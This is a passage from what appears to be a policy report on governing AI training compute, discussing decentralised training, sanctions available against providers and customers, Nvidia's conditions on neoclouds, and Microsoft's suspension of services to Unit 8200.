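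Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 40 days at the efficiency of the Pluralis-8B run would take about 128,000 similar machines. A network that large is conceivable, since Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. But its work suited independent home computers much better than training does, and nobody has organised volunteers on that scale to train a model.

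Stopping such networks would also mean losing their potential benefits. Kryś and colleagues note that the networks could make AI less concentrated in a few companies and let people train models on private data without handing it over. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to prepare defences.

### Whether an overseer would have to control all computing

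An overseer has to watch more computers when a job can be divided into smaller pieces. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology thinks this problem is inherent in the idea of governing AI. Mueller argues that "AI" is a loose label for many applications of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, so governing it requires governing chips, cloud companies, the internet, data and software together. The published version, *It's just distributed computing*, concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing".

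Mueller believes no state has enough authority to do this. He thinks trying would threaten free expression and competition, and could concentrate power dangerously. He would regulate particular applications instead. For instance, a rule for medical software would apply to a hospital's diagnostic system no matter where its developer trained it.

The usual reply is that an overseer can ignore nearly all of the world's computers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI hardware is tangible and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain. Infrequent synchronisation lets a developer spread its chips out, but the developer still needs the same number. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 38,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. If ten providers shared it equally, each would still have a contract for 3,800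 chips, worth roughly $25 million at $3 per chip-hour.

This answers Mueller well for frontier-scale work, and his alternative of regulating applications could miss a secret training run, which may not have an application yet. But his objection becomes stronger as the threshold falls. Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000 at the prices in Rahman's study, so a treaty that required registration of every larger cluster would cover many universities and medium-sized companies. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, an overseer would have to keep lowering the threshold towards the level of ordinary computing.

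The size and hardware of future decentralised runs would help settle the disagreement. If someone trained a model near the frontier mostly on consumer graphics cards, the scarcity of AI chips would no longer help an overseer much. If the largest runs still depended on a few hundred or a few thousand export-controlled chips, looking for those runs through the supply chain would remain practical.

Governments could also test whether sharing records exposes divided work. Several providers could give an overseer a few months of real rental records, including those of a cooperating customer who had secretly divided a large run among them. If the overseer could find the run from a few hundred large contracts, with few false alarms, that would be good evidence against Mueller's description of compute governance. His description would be much closer to the truth if the overseer needed everyone's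 internet traffic or records of every small rental.

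## Cutting off access and other sanctions

Suppose the combined records show that one customer has spread an illegal training run over providers in Osaka, Sydney, Frankfurt and Toronto. A government with territorial control over all four sites could send officers to switch the machines off. An overseer without that control has to get others to act, such as the providers, the chip supplier or the host states. Depending on who acts, the run might stop within minutes or finish.

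### The range of sanctions

The table lists the fastest sanctions first.

| Sanction | Whose cooperation it needs | When it affects the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the account | The provider | Within minutes |
| Disabling the chips remotely | The chip maker, which would have to build in the function | Minutes to weeks, once such chips exist |
| Ending the lease | The provider, and perhaps a court | Days to months |
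| Withholding new chips | The chip supplier and its resellers | Gradually, over years |
| Ending software support | The software maker | Gradually, over months or years |
| Fining the provider or customer | A regulator or court that can reach its assets | Often after the run has finished |
| Measures against the host state | The overseer's own government, then the host | Months or years |

To suspend an account, the provider blocks the customer's login and stops its jobs. Under a bare-metal lease, it can disconnect the machines from the network or cut their power. Heim and colleagues also describe milder steps. The provider could stop only the suspicious job, or reduce the customer's capacity while the overseer investigates. It could also withhold the chips for a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

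Suspension stops the computing, but the customer may still have the unfinished model. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can restart it after a fault. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a full saved copy might be about 10 terabytes, which a customer could download in a little over two hours on a 10-gigabit line. The customer could then continue the run at another provider, so the overseer has to warn other large providers quickly.

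Ending the lease lets the provider rent the machines to someone else, but the customer may sue. Without an exit clause like the one reported in the Osaka lease, the provider might have to pay damages for obeying a foreign government.

Fines usually come well after the violation. In April 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, about 19 months after the last sale. BIS said the fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit from the sales, so it might deter other companies. But BIS could collect it because Seagate does much of its business in the United States.

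Withholding supplies can work quickly against a manufacturer. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, because ZTE had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE needed American components for every new product, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. A data centre that already has its chips can keep working under a similar ban.

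Ending software support would also take time to have an effect. Nvidia could deny an operator security fixes and new versions of CUDA, but the installed version would still run. The operator would have trouble later, when new models needed functions that the old software lacked. It might also find a substitute. Huawei lost Google's support for Android in 2019 and developed its own operating system.

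Remote disabling could stop chips without the operator's help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests hardware that lets an authority shut down a large cluster remotely, or that shuts it down automatically above a threshold. It also includes offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed permit to keep working for a fixed time or amount of computation. If permits lasted 30 days, a chip would stop at most 30 days after the overseer decided not to renew its permit, and 15 days after on average. The paper acknowledges that some mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Nvidia opposes kill switches and argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit them.

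Measures against the host state are slow, but they can change what the host does at every site. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring 30 days' notice before anyone exported American AI chips from its territory. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was drafting limits on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, and American pressure probably contributed to Malaysia's decision. The rule applied to chips leaving the country, so it would not have stopped a Chinese customer from renting chips in Malaysia.

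### Renting and owning under sanction

A customer that rents its chips is easier to stop than one that owns them, because it has no hardware to keep. Suppose a company uses 5,000 B200s, the number in the Osaka lease, at 40 percent utilisation:

5,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 = 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

If a company rents its chips, it loses access to them as soon as the provider suspends its account. If it owns them, an overseer may only be able to deny it new ones. A company that normally replaces its chips evenly over five years, and keeps retiring old ones on schedule, would then lose a fifth of its original capacity each year.

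| Time since the sanction | Capacity after account suspension | Capacity after refusal of new chips | Total FLOP performed despite the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days | 0 percent | 98.6 percent | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 0 percent | 80 percent | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 years | 0 percent | 60 percent | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 years | 0 percent | 0 percent | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

The owner could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of the refusal. Even the 20 percent annual loss is probably too high, because companies often replace working chips when better ones appear, whereas a sanctioned owner could keep its chips for longer. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded roughly 200 failures of GPUs or their memory in 54 days. That would be about 8 percent a year if every failure destroyed a chip, but Meta could presumably repair or restart many of them.

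Refusing new chips is more effective at keeping a company from the frontier. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI found, a leading run would need 25 times as much compute after two years, while the sanctioned company would have 60 percent of its original fleet. But the refusal works only if the company can't get chips from smugglers. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 rack priced at about $600,000 internationally sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, so a smuggler could gain up to $2.2 million a rack before expenses.

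Account suspension is fast only if the provider obeys. Datasection's client in Osaka had agreed to pay $135 million a year, so if Datasection suspended it, Datasection would lose more than $11 million a month until it found another client. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that B300 rental prices fell by about 7 percent in a month as Asian data centres looked for American customers. If Datasection rented the chips out again immediately at a price 7 percent lower, it would lose only about $9.5 million a year.

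If the provider refuses to cut off a customer, the overseer can only fine the provider or withhold chips from it, as the American rule allows for operators that miss its 90-day deadline. In that case, the customer could keep computing for years.

A customer may also have paid for the machines. If Apex's $2.12 billion deposit with Megaspeed covered the price of the hardware, Apex could perhaps claim the servers when the rental ended. An overseer would want the lease to specify who owns them and where they may be moved.

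### Nvidia's conditions on its buyers

Nvidia can refuse a neocloud's next order without a court's permission, and in 2026 it reportedly began using that power to limit neoclouds' business with Chinese firms. Its requirement that at least 51 percent of a cloud partner's services go to non-Chinese firms dates from that summer, months before the American rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not published the requirement in writing.

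Without a text, operators can't be sure what the 51 percent refers to. The *Financial Times* report spoke of services, TechRadar of revenue, and CNBC of GPUs. Suppose an operator rents 550 chips to Chinese customers at $2.50 an hour and 450 to others at $3.20. Its Chinese customers use 55 percent of the chips but provide only 49 percent of the revenue:

(550 × 2.50) ÷ (550 × 2.50 + 450 × 3.20) ≈ 0.49

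The operator would pass a test based on revenue and fail one based on chips.

Nvidia added conditions beyond its Fleet Intelligence tracking requirement. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must also disclose their customers and how much capacity each customer needs. Nvidia can reportedly reclaim chips if the data centre they were meant for is delayed. Nvidia declined to comment on The Information's report.

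The November rule restricts renting computing capacity to Chinese companies only above a threshold, but sellers of Nvidia's chips then went further. According to CNBC's sources, they told neoclouds that they would not supply any GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, distinguishes these warnings from Nvidia's own, which concerned the proposed Remote Access Security Act.

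Sellers have an understandable reason to be stricter than the law. A seller earns the same from a chip whether or not the neocloud has Chinese customers, but if the neocloud's answers are incomplete, BIS may presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. While other buyers are available, refusing every order that involves Chinese customers is cheaper than investigating each one. These refusals hurt small Chinese firms whose rentals would have been legal, and neoclouds that relied on those firms. One Singapore-based group told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

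This private enforcement helps an overseer because it reaches operators in many countries at once, and a company that wants the next generation of chips has good reason to comply. But Nvidia answers mainly to its shareholders, and its interests can differ from an overseer's. When AFP asked about the 51 percent requirement, Nvidia replied that American policy encourages clouds "to win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. The requirement seems to discourage them from doing so.

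BIS can punish Nvidia and its resellers for selling too freely. It has much less reason to object when they refuse a lawful sale, although BIS (2026) describes its policy as promoting American technology abroad "for legitimate commercial purposes". Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has set up a committee to oversee export compliance and national-security policy, with help from outside experts. But the committee is part of Nvidia, and published descriptions of it include no right of appeal for neoclouds or their customers. A neocloud could complain to a competition authority or sue over a broken contract, but it would risk damaging its relationship with its main supplier. A Chinese start-up that never had a contract with Nvidia would have even fewer options.

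### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a cloud company cutting off a powerful foreign customer involves Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes and find grounds for arresting people.

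Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the Israeli government ran on other companies' clouds. In August it said that Azure's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help with a second review.

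Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published the first results on 25 September. He said investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but had not opened the customer's content, because Microsoft had promised to keep it private. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

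Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to provide cybersecurity services. The suspension was narrower than closing the ministry's whole account but wider than blocking one use of the data.

The review took seven weeks, but the customer needed only days to move its data. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have taken the data out of the Netherlands soon after the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to AWS. Amazon did not comment. The newspaper put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would take a little over a week to transfer at 100 gigabits per second. An Israeli security official said the suspension did not harm the military's operations.

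Amazon might have found it harder to do what Microsoft did. In October 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Amazon and Google forbids them to suspend the government's access, even if the government breaks their terms of service. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

The case mostly concerned stored data, which is easier to move than a large cluster's workload. Still, it shows that a provider can act on billing and business records without reading a customer's files. It also shows that such action can depend heavily on outside information, since Microsoft had those records all along but began the second review only after journalists told it what to look for.

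### Why states want their own compute

Access can also be cut off for customers who have done nothing wrong. Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost access to its Microsoft email and data in July 2025, a few days after the EU sanctioned it. India had not imposed those sanctions, and Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Nayara could sue in its own country, where Microsoft has a large business, but a smaller customer abroad might not have had either advantage.

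The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but in October the court confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative. Denmark's digital ministry had announced in June that it would also move its staff off Microsoft's office software. A government that worries about losing access to email and office software has at least as much reason to worry about losing access to AI compute.

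By August 2025, China was reportedly telling publicly owned data centres to get more than half of their chips from domestic producers, according to Martindale's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers*. That November, Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) described guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. Reuters also found that Chinese AI data-centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion of state funding since 2021.

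American restrictions were probably only part of the reason, because Beijing also wants to support Chinese chipmakers. China has not yet replaced foreign compute. Tom's Hardware puts its 2026 supply of AI chips at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas, and its demand at well over 5 million. Chinese companies therefore still rent compute abroad where they can.

Each time an overseer cuts off access, customers have more reason to leave the providers it oversees. An overseer can try to govern China's overseas compute through foreign providers, and the Institute for Progress expects that compute to reach about a third of China's total. If repeated suspensions persuaded Chinese companies to move the work home, they would have less compute for a while, but the overseer would lose the customer records, the usage data and the power to suspend their access.

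Building data centers at home doesn't always bring full independence. The EU plans to fund several AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and will probably have to buy most of those chips from American companies. The gigafactories would protect Europe if a foreign provider suspended its account, but not if a supplier refused to sell it new chips. Europe would have years to respond to a chip cutoff but only minutes after an account suspension, so the extra cost of building at home may be worthwhile.

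### Notice, appeal and continuity

An overseer could make lawful customers less afraid of a cut-off by setting out in advance the grounds for one, who decides and how to appeal. Notice of a particular cut-off is harder to give, because a guilty customer could use the time to keep computing. With five days' warning, a customer with 758 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform another 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1 percent of the EU threshold. The 36,000-chip cluster planned in Malaysia could perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ and pass the threshold within the notice period. It would make sense to give small customers notice, but to suspend very large runs immediately and hold a hearing soon afterwards.

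The hearing has to be quick because many suspicions will be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, a good classifier flagged about 30 honest customers and 20 guilty ones. Suppose the overseer suspended them all. The honest customers would lose a total of 150 days of service if hearings were held after five days, and 2,100 days if they were held after ten weeks. The provider could reduce the harm further by stopping only the suspected training run, so that the customer keeps its other services and can still read its own business data.

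Existing appeals processes are often weak. A company on the US Entity List can ask a committee of government departments to remove it, but the committee adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. An independent tribunal with judges from both the host state and the overseer's state would be more convincing, particularly if suspensions expired unless the tribunal renewed them. Nvidia could improve its own system much more simply by writing down its conditions and giving reasons when it refuses an order.

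Under a continuity clause, a provider promises customers that it will keep a service running during a dispute. In April 2025 Microsoft offered European governments a binding promise to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to take over if it had to stop. Denmark's digital ministry announced its move away from Microsoft less than two months later. Microsoft could lose in court, and a partner with the code would still need chips to run it.

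A contract clause that restricts suspension too tightly would protect customers who break the rules. If the Project Nimbus contract does forbid any suspension, a provider ordered by an overseer to suspend service over a breach would have to violate either the contract or the order. A better clause would protect ordinary services, such as a hospital's use of a finished model, but allow immediate suspension of training above an agreed number of FLOP. On a bare-metal lease, the provider often can't reliably tell those uses apart, so the customer would have to run them on separate machines to get the protection.
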